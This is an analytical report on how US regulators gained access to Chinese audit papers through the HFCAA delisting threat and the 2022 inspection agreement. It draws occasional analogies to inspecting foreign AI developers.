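A penalty works best when the penalized party can end the violation. The audit firms could not do that without breaking Chinese orders, because the CSRC and other Chinese authorities decided whether papers could be released. A KPMG witness said his firm could not live with the consequences of an American ban, but had to comply with Chinese law. China could revoke the firm's licence for its whole domestic business and imprison its staff. At PwC, audits of US-listed Chinese companies made up 10 to 15 percent of the business, so even a permanent US ban would have left most of the firm intact.

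The Chinese authorities felt the penalty only indirectly. When the five firms told them about the American charges in December 2012, officials repeated that the papers could not go directly to the SEC and said it was up to the firms how to respond to the proceedings.

The pressure had some effect. The CSRC gave the SEC no audit papers before the charges and began providing them in the month of the hearing. It had told Deloitte a year earlier that it wanted to end the deadlock, and the timing suggests that the litigation probably helped. But China provided papers only through its own regulator and still refused to let firms deal directly with Washington. The arrangement did not include routine inspections by the PCAOB.

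Fining a foreign AI developer for turning inspectors away would have the same weakness if its government had ordered it to refuse. The developer might hand over test results or internal documents that its government had cleared, as the auditors did, but it could not admit anyone to a data centre against the state's wishes. A developer that refuses for its own commercial reasons is less like the auditors, because it can change its mind, and a large enough penalty may persuade it to.

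### The 2013 memorandum

While the SEC was pursuing the firms, the PCAOB tried diplomacy. In May 2013 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance. Each side could ask the other for audit documents it needed for an investigation. The memorandum expressly covered working papers and let the PCAOB pass them to the SEC if it notified the Chinese side.

The agreement seemed to work at first. In June the Chinese regulators described a procedure in which the firms would remove the secrets, have a Chinese lawyer certify the work, and ask the client to confirm it. In July the CSRC sent two people to KPMG to start screening papers on two companies. A KPMG witness understood this to be a response to requests from the PCAOB.

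But the memorandum promised help only where it was "consistent with the domestic laws" of each country. A 1994 memorandum between the SEC and the CSRC had also let China refuse help that was contrary to its public interest, and a 2006 document promised "timely and thorough assistance", again subject to domestic law. Atkins told the judge that these agreements showed steady progress, but they could equally be read as repeating a promise that China was free not to keep.

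The exception was especially convenient for China because its government wrote the domestic law and decided what counted as secret. It could tighten or loosen its obligations without breaking the agreement, and in 2019 it passed a stricter law. The PCAOB later complained that China had not cooperated enough to give it timely access to documents and testimony for its enforcement cases.

The memorandum also covered only investigations. It did not give the PCAOB the right to carry out routine inspections, in which the PCAOB itself chooses which audits to review.

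### The 2016 pilot inspection

The PCAOB tried to close this gap with a trial inspection in 2016, so that the two sides could test the procedure on a small scale before agreeing on regular inspections. The trial failed because the Chinese authorities withheld some of the audit papers and blacked out parts of others.

Missing pages do more harm to an inspection than to a fraud investigation. An investigator looking for false sales can still use the remaining invoices and bank records. An inspector has to judge whether the auditor did enough work to support its opinion, and the file is the main evidence of that work. If a page is missing, the inspector cannot tell whether the auditor did a careful test or none at all. A dishonest auditor could also hide poor work by claiming that the pages were secret. The Chinese regulators had seen this risk, and in February 2013 they told Deloitte not to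 remove material merely because it made the firm look bad.

Deloitte's review of the solar company's papers suggests that a narrower approach was possible, since the secrets in them took up little space and were mostly outside the core audit evidence. But that was a single private company, and a state-owned oil producer's papers might have been harder to redact. The PCAOB would also have needed a way to check that the redacted passages really were secret, and neither the memorandum nor the pilot provided one.

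The pilot did not lead to regular inspections. Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations* reports that, by December 2021, the PCAOB had never completed a full inspection of an audit firm based in mainland China. The PCAOB said the Chinese authorities' positions had kept the two sides from concluding agreements or carrying them out, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (2021). By then Congress had passed the HFCAA, which put the listed companies themselves at risk of delisting.

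## How did the threat of delisting work?

The SEC had spent years threatening audit firms that could not release their papers without the Chinese government's permission. Congress instead threatened the American listings of Chinese companies, which the Chinese government had reason to protect. Under the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (HFCAA), which President Trump signed on 18 December 2020, a company can lose its US listing if its government blocks American inspections of its auditor.

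The bill had been in the Senate for a year when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain listed on Nasdaq, revealed in April 2020 that staff had invented about 2.2 billion yuan ($310 million) of its 2019 sales. This new fraud gave the bill momentum, and the Senate passed it the following month and the House in December. Congress had previously given the regulators little support, and Fried and Groswald Ozery attribute its new interest to the growing tension between the two countries.

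### From a finding to a trading ban

The HFCAA works in four steps:

1. The PCAOB determines that it cannot completely inspect or investigate audit firms in a foreign jurisdiction because of a position that an authority there has taken.
2. The SEC goes through companies' annual reports and identifies those that used one of these firms.
3. If the SEC identifies a company for every annual report it files in a year, that year counts as a "non-inspection year" for the company.
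4. After three non-inspection years in a row (two since December 2022), the SEC must ban trading in the company's shares, both on exchanges and over the counter.

A company can get the ban lifted by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. If it then has one more non-inspection year, the SEC must ban it again, this time for at least five years. Companies on the SEC's list must also show that their home government does not own or control them, and foreign ones must name any Chinese Communist Party officials on their boards. Fried and Groswald Ozery think these disclosures are of little use to investors, since the party can pressure any Chinese company whether or not its officials sit on the board.

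In 2015 the SEC settled with the audit firms rather than force their clients off the exchanges. The HFCAA removed the SEC's discretion at the last step, where it "shall prohibit" trading. But the PCAOB still has to judge whether its access is complete, and it could judge leniently if it feared a mass delisting.

The Act does not define complete inspection, so the PCAOB adopted Rule 6100, which took effect in November 2021. In its filing with the SEC, the board listed three things it must be able to do: choose which audits and possible violations to examine; get timely access to people and papers, and keep and use what it gets; and do the rest of its work as US law and its own rules require. Failure on any of these may be enough for the board to determine that it cannot inspect completely, and it does not have to attempt an inspection that it expects a government to block. Any authority can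 be the obstacle, including a data protection agency or a provincial government, so the CSRC's cooperation alone would not satisfy the rule.

The PCAOB can make a determination about a single audit firm, but it expected most determinations to cover a whole jurisdiction. In its filing, the board considers a country that withholds only the audit papers of state-owned companies. If the board acted against one firm at a time, such a company could switch auditors whenever its current one became subject to a determination. The board would therefore ask whether any firm in the country would face the same obstacle if it took on such a client. If so, the determination would cover every firm based there, including those with no state-owned clients.

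This design greatly increased the pressure. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *The Appropriate Legal Process for the Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* (2025) points out that one blocked audit could, in principle, lead to a finding against a whole jurisdiction if the refusal reflected a general policy. An internet company with nothing to hide could therefore lose its listing because of a dispute over an oil company's geological data.

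The board made its first determinations on 16 December 2021, for mainland China and Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB (2021), 15 audit firms based there had signed reports for 191 public companies in the 13 months to the end of September. Those companies had a combined global market value of about $1.9 trillion. Linklaters' *SEC finalizes Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act rules* reports that the board named 63 audit firms, including the local branches of the Big Four, so a company could not avoid the threat of delisting by switching between these branches.

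The first trading bans could have come in 2024. By May 2022 both houses of Congress had passed bills to cut the period from three years to two, which would bring the first bans forward to 2023, but they had not agreed on a common text. The cut became law only in December 2022, as part of a government spending act. By then China had let the inspectors in and the PCAOB had withdrawn its determinations, which Winston & Strawn's *PCAOB Resets the Clock on Delisting for China-Based Companies* (2023) describes as resetting the clock. The two-year limit was therefore likely during the negotiations, but not yet law.

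### When would a government give way?

China's choice can be written as a simple condition. A state admits inspectors when the loss it expects from exclusion exceeds the cost it puts on disclosure:

p × L > C

L is the loss if the other country carries out its threat, p is the probability that it will, and C is the harm from letting foreigners read the files, including any damage to the government's authority.

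Suppose that a ban would destroy 5 percent of the companies' $1.9 trillion value, or $95 billion, and that Chinese officials think a ban is 80 percent likely. The expected loss is $76 billion, so they should open the files if they value secrecy at less than that. Both percentages are illustrative, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much it valued secrecy. The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

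| Illustrative case | Value of companies | Share lost | Probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $1.9 trillion | 5% | 80% | $76 billion |
| Officials doubt the threat | $1.9 trillion | 5% | 10% | $9.5 billion |
| Lower company values | $776 billion | 5% | 80% | $31 billion |
| Inspection removes only part of the risk | $1.9 trillion | 5% | 45 points lower | $43 billion |

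The low-probability case resembles the SEC's earlier threat to ban the audit firms. A nearly automatic ban made the threat more believable without increasing the punishment.

The third case uses a count by a US congressional commission, cited by Fried and Groswald Ozery. The commission valued Chinese companies on American exchanges at $775.6 billion in September 2022, down from $2.2 trillion at the end of 2020. China therefore had less to lose by the time it signed, although fear of delisting may have caused some of the fall.

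In the last case, admitting inspectors lowers the risk of a ban without ending it. Yu (2022) reports that a Goldman Sachs model used market prices to estimate how likely investors thought delisting was. The estimate peaked at 95 percent in March 2022 and was still 50 percent just after the August agreement. The agreement probably caused only part of that fall. If it had caused all of it, it would have reduced the risk to China by 45 percentage points, rather than the full 80 in the basic example.

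The condition also leaves out who bears the loss. Americans owned many of the shares, and a government might care more about a company's ability to raise money than about its share price. Some Chinese officials may even have welcomed a ban if it led the companies to move their listings home. All of this would lower the effective value of L.

A law on AI could copy the jurisdiction-wide rule. If a government turned inspectors away from one lab, all of the country's AI companies would be shut out of a large market. The government would have more to lose than if only that lab were shut out, since one lab might have few customers abroad. But the other companies would be punished for a refusal they had no part in, as China's internet companies would have been.

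### Did the threat cause the agreement?

The timing is the best evidence that the threat of delisting worked. Posner's *Time Running Out Under the HFCAA* summarises a May 2022 speech by YJ Fischer, the head of the SEC's international office. She said the PCAOB had been trying to inspect mainland firms since 2007, and had inspected only a few small firms in Hong Kong before China blocked inspections there as well after 2010.

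China did not give way when Congress passed the HFCAA, and in 2021 it added another legal barrier, the Data Security Law. Its position changed in the spring of 2022, after the PCAOB had made its determinations and as the SEC was naming companies. In March, as Chinese shares fell steeply, a financial policy committee chaired by Vice Premier Liu He said that the two countries' regulators were working on a plan for cooperation. The PCAOB opened three investigations that month, and according to the PCAOB (2022) the CSRC began helping it get documents in April. Also in April, the CSRC published its draft rules, which dropped the demand that Chinese officials lead inspections.

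Fischer calculated that the PCAOB would have to finish its work by early November for the companies to avoid delisting under the HFCAA. The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August, and the inspectors completed their fieldwork in Hong Kong in November. China would probably not have kept so closely to this timetable if the American deadline had not mattered.

Chinese officials never said that they were yielding to a threat. In May 2022 the CSRC said the dispute should be solved "by cooperation on the basis of equality" and called its own attitude positive and constructive. A government giving in to pressure would probably say the same, so these statements are weak evidence about whether the threat worked. The PCAOB credits the HFCAA with giving it leverage, but it had an interest in saying so, since Congress had written the law and expected results.

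Studies of the companies show that the threat of delisting was costly well before any ban. Yicai Global's *Chinese Tech Stocks Tumble After US SEC Moves Forward With Delisting Law* reports that more than 40 Chinese technology shares fell by over 10 percent in one day in March 2021, when the SEC began to apply the delisting law. That figure probably overstates the law's effect, because the investment firm Archegos, which had bet heavily on some of the same shares with borrowed money, collapsed that week.

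Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) offer a better test by comparing Chinese companies that already had a second listing in Hong Kong with those listed only in the United States. They used the SEC's adoption of its final rules on 2 December 2021 as a natural experiment. The companies with a second listing had returns 14.88 percent higher on average. This suggests that investors expected delisting to hurt companies with nowhere else to trade, and that a Hong Kong listing removed much of the danger. The estimated loss of 5 percent may therefore be too low for companies listed only in the United States.

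*Foregone Growth and Missing IPO* (Liu and Wu, 2025) found that the growth of various inputs at US-listed Chinese companies fell by 5 to 13 percentage points relative to similar companies listed in Hong Kong. If officials in Beijing saw the same slowdown, they had a reason to act before the ban took effect. These studies show that the companies suffered, but none has direct evidence of how the Chinese government decided, so the link between that harm and the agreement is an inference.

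The main rival explanation is that China's economy was weak, and Beijing wanted to calm investors and avoid another quarrel in a bad year. In mid-2022, IFLR's *PCAOB audit requirements for US-listed Chinese companies* cited a lawyer at an international bank who said that cutting ties with the United States would materially damage China's economy, so Beijing was likely to be more flexible. The lawyer added that the war in Ukraine had shown how readily Western countries would stand together.

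The weak economy probably mattered because it gave China a reason to take the threat seriously, not as a separate cause. Without the HFCAA, the companies' listings would have been safe, and a slowdown would have given China little reason to open audit files. In terms of the condition, a bad year makes L larger, so the same threat might fail in a good year.

China had also made disclosure less risky for itself. From February 2022, companies with data on at least a million users had to pass a cybersecurity review before listing abroad, so the government could keep a company with sensitive data off the American market. Its regulators had already shown that they would act against a company even after it listed. They began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi within days of its New York listing in 2021, and Didi later delisted. By the time the government let American inspectors in, it had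 more control over which companies' files they could read.

The threat was probably necessary for the agreement, but it might not have been enough without the economic slowdown and these new controls. We can't test this properly because we can't observe what China would have done in the same slowdown without the HFCAA.

### The five companies that left

The risks of disclosure may have fallen most sharply on 12 August 2022, when PetroChina, Sinopec, its subsidiary Sinopec Shanghai Petrochemical, China Life Insurance and the Aluminum Corporation of China announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. *Five Chinese firms announce plans to delist from US on same day* (2022), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says the announcements came minutes apart and the CSRC issued a statement shortly afterwards. The CSRC said that the companies had acted for their own commercial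 reasons. Orrick's *Capital Markets Alert* (2022) quotes its remark that listings and delistings are "both common in capital markets".

The companies had real commercial reasons to delist. PetroChina's American securities represented about 0.45 percent of its share capital, and the company complained of a "considerable administrative burden" in keeping them listed. It had never raised further capital through its US listing, and all five companies kept their listings in Hong Kong and mainland China. These facts explain why the companies had little to lose by leaving. But the facts had been true for years, so they do little to explain why all five decided to leave on the same afternoon.

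Fischer had suggested something similar in her May speech, when she said that China could withdraw companies that were "too sensitive to comply" and bring the rest into line with the inspection rules. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies saw the August departures as a good sign for the talks, because they expected China to decide which companies could list in America and face inspection. Kai Zhan, a Chinese lawyer, saw them as a warning that China was losing patience. The agreement two weeks later fits the Jefferies view better.

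An exit like this could lead China to admit the inspectors even if the Americans did not increase their threat. Suppose China put the cost of opening all the files at $100 billion, of which $70 billion came from state-owned companies, and its expected loss from a ban at $76 billion. It would refuse. If the state-owned companies left, the cost would fall to $30 billion, while the expected loss would hardly change because those companies had so little at stake in New York. China would then admit the inspectors.

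A weakness in this story is that the PCAOB inspects past audits. *Five Chinese state-owned companies, under scrutiny in US, will delist from NYSE* (Shen, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reported on the day of the announcements that the departures would therefore not bring China into compliance. After the agreement, the PCAOB's chair repeated the point in *PCAOB Chair Williams Delivers Remarks at CII Fall Conference* (Williams, 2022), saying that delisting was "not an escape hatch" because the board still needed to know about wrongdoing in earlier years.

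The board acted on this when it tested the agreement, deliberately choosing audits of the kinds that China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned companies. It has not named the companies, so it is unclear whether any of the five was among them. Either way, the board could still inspect some sensitive old files despite the departures.

Departures from the US market limited what the PCAOB could inspect later. Once a company leaves, its auditor stops producing new files that the PCAOB can demand, and the old ones become less revealing each year. By Fried and Groswald Ozery's count, thirteen companies controlled by China's central state asset agency had American listings when the HFCAA passed. Four lost their listings under US orders against companies with alleged military ties, and the other nine left voluntarily. The last two, both airlines, left in February 2023.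 The group of companies to which China conceded access therefore no longer included its most sensitive members.

This result was tolerable for American investors, because someone who cannot buy PetroChina shares in New York has less need of an American check on its auditor. The same manoeuvre would be much more harmful with AI. A state could withdraw its most advanced lab, the one that most needs inspecting, from foreign markets and let inspectors into the others. The withdrawn lab would go on training models, and a model that could help people attack computer networks abroad would be just as dangerous if its developer no longer sold anything there.

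### Who would a ban have hurt?

Fried and Groswald Ozery accept that the HFCAA gained access for the inspectors, but they expect it to do American investors more harm than good. They think the benefits of inspection are modest. Inspection can improve audits, and they cite research finding that auditors the PCAOB can inspect do better work. But auditors often miss fraud, and good accounts do not stop a company's controlling shareholders from later taking its money. The reverse-merger frauds had already shown that American authorities can do little about this.

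But they also weigh the harm that would follow if China shut the inspectors out again, which they consider substantially likely. They suggest that China might do so out of national pride, because of rivalry between agencies, or because it wants its technology companies delisted. It has tried to attract them home, for example by opening a new market for technology shares in Shanghai in 2019. Under the HFCAA, China can force them out of New York simply by refusing an inspection, and then blame the Americans.

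The effect on shareholders would depend on the company's size. A large company such as Alibaba could swap its American shares for ones that trade in Hong Kong. Alibaba announced in July 2022 that it would upgrade its Hong Kong listing to a primary one. Its shareholders might still lose the protection of US securities law, have to change brokers, or sell cheaply to avoid the trouble. But Fried and Groswald Ozery count more than 215 US-listed Chinese companies that were too small in September 2022 to qualify for a secondary listing in Hong Kong.

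The owners of a smaller company could profit by buying out its American shareholders at a low price. For example, the founders of the internet security company Qihoo 360 took it private in 2016 at a valuation of $9.3 billion and relisted it in Shanghai in 2018 at more than $60 billion. They did this without a trading ban. If a ban were approaching, other shareholders would rush to sell, and an owner who had waited could pay even less. Fried and Groswald Ozery call this a gift to the people from whom investors most need protection.

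They also see a paradox in the law. Congress wanted to expose the Chinese state's influence over companies listed in America, but the threat of delisting makes these companies and their auditors more dependent on the state's goodwill, because they need official permission to satisfy the inspectors.

Defenders of the HFCAA can reply that it worked without a single trading ban under its rules. The PCAOB says investors are safer because its inspectors can now find faults in audits that nobody outside China had been able to check. If China obstructs inspections, the PCAOB can issue a new determination without waiting for the annual review. Defenders can also argue that exempting China would be unfair because it would reward the one government that had refused inspections.

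The critics are right that a ban would hurt the investors it was meant to protect, and the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation lists similar harms. But a threat can be useful even if carrying it out would be a mistake, as long as the other side believes it. The HFCAA made China more likely to believe the threat by taking the final decision away from the SEC. This also meant that American shareholders would be hurt if China still refused inspections.

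Fried and Groswald Ozery would rather bar only new listings from countries that block inspections, and press China to help catch fraudsters. Their plan would spare people who already own Chinese shares, but it would also have removed the threat to companies already listed, which were worth $1.9 trillion. Chinese companies raised $14 billion in initial public offerings on American exchanges in 2021 and $2 billion in 2024, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation. The threat of losing sums like these would probably not have persuaded China to open the audit files.

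## What did the 2022 agreement allow?

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's Ministry of Finance signed the agreement, called the Statement of Protocol, on 26 August 2022. It came with two further protocols on inspections and investigations, according to the law firm Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*. The parties kept the text private, so outsiders know it only through each government's published summaries. Both governments said American inspectors would read Chinese audit papers and question Chinese auditors, but they gave quite different impressions of how closely Chinese officials would be involved.

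### The four commitments

In his *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations* (2022), Gary Gensler, who then chaired the SEC, listed four Chinese commitments:

- The PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect or investigate.
- Its staff see complete audit papers, without redactions.
- They can interview, or take testimony from, anyone at the audit firms concerned.
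- The PCAOB can pass what it learns to the SEC.

Each commitment dealt with an obstacle that the Americans had met before.

The 2022 agreement let the PCAOB freely choose which audits to inspect. China had previously demanded to lead inspections or have foreigners rely on Chinese findings, and had refused access to whole types of audit, including those of large state-owned companies. According to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the board has sole discretion over which firms, audits and possible violations it examines, "without consultation with, nor input from, Chinese authorities". If the host country could suggest which files to read, an inspector would probably see the auditor's best work.

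The 2022 agreement promised unredacted papers because missing and blacked-out pages had ruined the 2016 trial inspection. The law firm Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* cites the SEC's explanation that nobody may hold back or black out anything in an audit file "for any reason". This was a large change from the SEC's 2015 settlement with the audit firms, which let a firm hold back pages if it believed Chinese law required it.

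Chinese law forbids foreign regulators from collecting evidence directly in China, and the 2013 memorandum had not given the PCAOB timely testimony. Under the 2022 agreement, the board's investigators question witnesses themselves and use their own stenographers to produce the official English transcript. The stenographers matter because if Chinese officials made the record, the PCAOB would have to rely on their wording and translation when it disciplined an auditor.

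Gensler called the PCAOB's new right to transfer information to the SEC "unfettered". Under the 2013 memorandum, the PCAOB could pass papers to the SEC only if it notified the Chinese side, and the SEC had waited years for papers it requested from the CSRC. The SEC can now use the information for all its purposes, including enforcement, which Lee points out could in theory include cases against the listed companies themselves. The CSRC stressed that the oversight applies to audit firms, not to the companies they audit. If the American reading is right, China accepted that audit papers inspected in a routine check could become evidence against a Chinese company.

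### Viewing without copying

The agreement has a procedure for "restricted data", such as information that identifies individuals. Inspectors view this data in private and do not automatically receive a copy. Gensler said the PCAOB had already used view-only procedures in certain other countries.

The procedure has an important exception. Miller Canfield explains that the PCAOB can keep any information it reviews, including restricted data, if it needs the information to support its findings, and that it can send restricted data to the SEC. Suppose an inspector reviews a company's customer list and finds that the auditor never confirmed the largest balances. The inspector could keep the pages that prove this and leave the rest of the list behind. Without the exception, if the audit firm disputed the finding, the PCAOB would have only its inspector's notes as evidence.

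Han Kun noted just after the signing that the two sides still had to work out how to decide which data get this treatment. A broad definition would inconvenience the inspectors but, by the American account, would not stop them from reading anything.

State secrets are a bigger problem. When reporters asked how the agreement would protect sensitive information, the CSRC pointed to the draft secrecy rules, which make listed companies primarily responsible for the security of their information. Davis Polk inferred that the audited company would help decide whether material it gave its auditor contained secrets. A company might therefore keep a secret contract out of the audit file, and the PCAOB would receive a complete, unredacted file without it.

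This would let China protect some secrets without breaking the ban on redaction. But American standards require the file to hold the evidence for the auditor's conclusions, so an inspector could fault an auditor who had accepted a client's word about a contract without seeing it. An AI developer could leave things out of its files with less risk, because the rules on which records it must keep of its training runs and safety tests are much newer and looser than auditing standards. Even an inspector who received every file might not notice a gap.

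### The Chinese account

The CSRC gave its own account of the agreement on the day it was signed. According to CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), a CSRC official said the two sides would coordinate inspection plans in advance. American regulators had to obtain audit papers through the Chinese regulator and would question auditors "with the participation and assistance of the Chinese side". The agreement also let Chinese regulators inspect relevant firms in the United States.

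According to Han Kun's summary of the Chinese statements, each side would do its best to give full assistance "within the scope permitted by law", a qualification that the American summaries leave out. A similar phrase had made the 2013 memorandum nearly useless.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), published before the inspections began, describes several ways China could exploit its role. China could use the planning talks to influence which firms the PCAOB selected, or slow the delivery of papers. It could also call information sensitive, or limit what the mainland branches of the big audit networks sent to Hong Kong, where the American inspectors would be working.

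The two accounts can be reconciled. The PCAOB can choose an audit on its own and then discuss with the CSRC when the papers will arrive. The papers can pass through the CSRC with no pages removed, although the CSRC can read them first. This route fits China's Securities Law, which allows cooperation between regulators. Each government could therefore say that the other had respected its law.

The interviews are harder to judge. American investigators may question Chinese auditors directly, but the auditors would be answering in front of officials whose colleagues can shut down their firm. Many people in that position would answer truthfully but volunteer nothing, and the number of interviews the PCAOB held would not show how candid the witnesses had been.

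### The unpublished text

The Congressional Research Service writes that China reportedly asked the SEC not to disclose the agreement, and that the SEC and the PCAOB have sometimes kept the details of agreements with other countries private too. The text was evidently still not public in March 2024, when the House Oversight Committee's *PCAOB Request on PRC Audits* (2024) asked the board for a complete copy with all attachments. Neither government appears to have published it since.

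Outsiders therefore cannot confirm how the agreement defines restricted data, what Chinese officials may do when they "assist" at an interview, or whether Chinese law overrides China's promises. The last gap is the most serious because, if the agreement contains the exception that Han Kun describes, China might be able to narrow access by passing a new law, without breaking the agreement. The American summaries suggest that the promises are firmer than this, but they are weak evidence about an exception that favors China, since only the American side wrote them.

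### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

On the day of the signing, Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said that the agreement gave complete access on paper, "with no loopholes and no exceptions", but that the real test would be in practice (PCAOB, 2022). Gensler said that inspectors had to be in place by mid-September to have any chance of finishing that year.

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. The PCAOB said it had picked the firms by its usual method, in which it considers the risks posed by each firm and its clients. It told the Chinese authorities and the firms about its choices only after signing the agreement.

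The inspectors examined eight audits, selected in stages. They began with three at one firm and two at the other, all of types that China had previously closed to them. After the firms supplied more detail, the inspectors added one audit from each firm where the firm had done part of the work for another auditor. They added the eighth after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork.

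The late additions are the most convincing part of the test. Chinese officials had some weeks to look through the first five files before the inspectors arrived, but much less time to prepare the ones added later. If they had needed to clean up every file before releasing it, the additions would probably have caused delays or gaps. The PCAOB reported neither, and said the authorities had provided everything it requested on time, without withholding or redacting any information.

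Inspectors read thousands of pages on site. They also asked for one batch of documents halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, to test whether they could take papers away. The Chinese authorities met both deadlines.

The PCAOB tested its access for investigations separately. On 22 August, four days before the signing, it gave the CSRC a list of witnesses it wanted to question in October and November. The CSRC arranged for them to appear, and the PCAOB finished taking their testimony on 11 November, as planned.

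### The verdict of 15 December

On 15 December 2022 the board voted to withdraw its 2021 determinations for mainland China and Hong Kong. It concluded that it had freely chosen its targets, seen complete audit papers, kept the information it needed and had direct access to the people involved. In the SEC's *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022), Gensler said that China had honored all four commitments, "at least in 2022". He added that the finding was about access, not the quality of the audits.

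The test is good evidence that China would open difficult files when it had a strong reason to. But it covered only two firms, when more than 30 Chinese audit firms were registered with the PCAOB. Chinese officials also knew that one obstructed inspection could restart the process toward a trading ban for about 200 companies, so their behavior that autumn is weaker evidence of what they would do once the threat had receded.

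Outsiders also cannot tell whether the inspectors read files as sensitive as an oil company's, because the PCAOB has not named the companies whose audits it inspected. The PCAOB said the types of audit it drew on included those of large state-owned companies. The Congressional Research Service had written in September that the first batch did not include state-owned companies managed by the central government. Both statements could be true, because local governments also own large companies and the inspectors added audits later.

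The PCAOB was also judging an agreement it had negotiated itself. Finding complete access let the board announce a historic success and avoid a finding of obstruction, which would have threatened American shareholders. But members of Congress were watching closely, and the board would have looked foolish if evidence of missing papers had emerged later.

The CSRC's statement on the result, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question Regarding Progress* (2022), supports much of the American account. The CSRC confirmed that the Americans had obtained working papers and taken testimony, but repeated that the papers had come through the Chinese regulator and that Chinese officials had taken part in the interviews. It also said that the Chinese side had given "proper treatment" to certain data, such as personal information, as the agreement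 provided.

The phrase "proper treatment" may conflict with the PCAOB's statement that China had redacted nothing. The two statements agree if the phrase meant showing the data without handing over copies, but not if it meant removing names before the inspectors saw the papers. The first reading seems more likely, because the American account is more specific and the CSRC had a reason to assure people at home that it had protected their data.

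The choice of Hong Kong also drew criticism. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group, asked in its *CPA Letter to PCAOB and SEC Regarding Chinese Companies' Compliance* why the inspectors had not been allowed into mainland China and how the PCAOB could reach a finding about a place it had not entered. The Congressional Research Service had also warned that working from Hong Kong would keep American officials at a distance.

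This objection matters less for audits, because the inspectors needed papers and people, and the Chinese side could bring both to them. They lost the chance to walk around the mainland firm's offices and speak to staff they had not asked to see, which might occasionally have turned up something useful. Inspectors of an AI developer would lose much more under the same arrangement if they needed to check the computers in a data centre.

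### Does the agreement let China withhold information?

On 16 July 2025, two Republican committee chairmen, Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar, asked the SEC and the PCAOB for an urgent briefing on the agreement. In their letter to the SEC (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025), they object that it lets the Chinese government control access to auditors and "withhold certain categories of information". They also complain that neither agency ever addressed the concerns Scott raised in September 2022.

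They are right about control, and the CSRC's own statements are the best evidence. Audit papers go through the CSRC, and its officials take part in interviews. A government in that position can delay or obstruct an inspection at any time, even if it never has.

Scott and Moolenaar's claim about withholding is much weaker. Their letter cites only the PCAOB's press release for the agreement, and in that release Williams promised inspectors complete papers "with all information included". They may have had the restricted data in mind, but according to the American account, inspectors can read such data and keep what they need. The PCAOB also reported that China withheld nothing in 2022. That finding does not show what the unpublished text permits, but it is better evidence of what happened that year than anything in the letter.

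In their letter, Scott and Moolenaar make a better point about a Chinese law outside the agreement. They write that the amended Counterespionage Law treats information about military ties, state ownership and party influence as national secrets. If so, a company may hide such facts from its auditor as well as from investors, and the PCAOB might not find them even if it read the auditor's entire file.

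SEC chair Paul Atkins said that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement, according to MLex's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*. The board can at least compare China's conduct with the agreement's actual text.

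## What did inspectors find, and has access lasted?

In May 2023 the PCAOB published the first inspection results, reporting serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits its inspectors had examined in Hong Kong the previous autumn. The deficient audits were all four from KPMG Huazhen and three of the four from PwC's Hong Kong firm. Erica Williams, who then chaired the PCAOB, called these rates "unacceptable", but said they were not unexpected in a place the board was inspecting for the first time.

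A deficiency of this kind means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still be correct.

### What the auditors left out

The PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP* (2023) identifies the audited companies only by letter, but it describes KPMG's mistakes in detail. Company A used several computer systems to record sales, liabilities and long-lived assets. KPMG checked a sample of changes to the software to see whether the company had reviewed and approved them. It did not check that the list it sampled from was complete, so the test could not have caught a change that someone had kept off the list. KPMG relied on data from the same systems in its other tests, which weakened those tests too.

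KPMG had also listed the accounting entries at Company A that met its own criteria for possible fraud, but it tested only some of them and had no good reason for leaving out the rest. To check the value of certain assets, it did little more than collect the company's schedule and a valuation report from the year before. At Company B, a consumer business, KPMG made the same mistake about software changes. It trusted the company's controls more than it should have, and so tested too few transactions.

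These are lapses in ordinary audit work, of the kind that redactions like those in the 2016 trial could have hidden.

PwC pointed out that the inspectors had not found any incorrect opinions on companies' financial statements, according to CFO Dive. The KPMG report lists none either. But the PCAOB counts an opinion as incorrect only if the inspection leads the company to restate its accounts or the auditor to withdraw or revise its opinion on the company's controls. The inspectors see the auditor's records and the company's public disclosures, but they cannot question the company's managers or examine its books, so they often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong.

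### How bad were the results?

Seven out of eight is 88 percent. The consulting firm Protiviti (2023) reports that PCAOB staff expected about 40 percent of all the audits they inspected in 2022 to have deficiencies this serious. The rate at the four biggest American firms that year was 26 percent, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

Eight audits is a small sample, but bad luck alone probably does not explain the gap. If each audit had a 40 percent chance of failing, the chance of seven or more failures would be:

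8 × 0.4⁷ × 0.6 + 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.9%

This calculation treats the audits as independent, which they were not. Teams at one firm use the same methods, and the mistake about software changes appeared in at least two of KPMG's files. The PCAOB's focus on risky audits cannot explain the gap, because it looks for them everywhere. But in 2022 it also deliberately chose the kinds of client that China had previously kept closed to inspectors, and these may have been harder to audit. We can also infer little about the firms' work as a whole from eight files. KPMG Huazhen led the audits of 30 companies and did part of the work on 77 more, and the inspectors reviewed parts of four audits.

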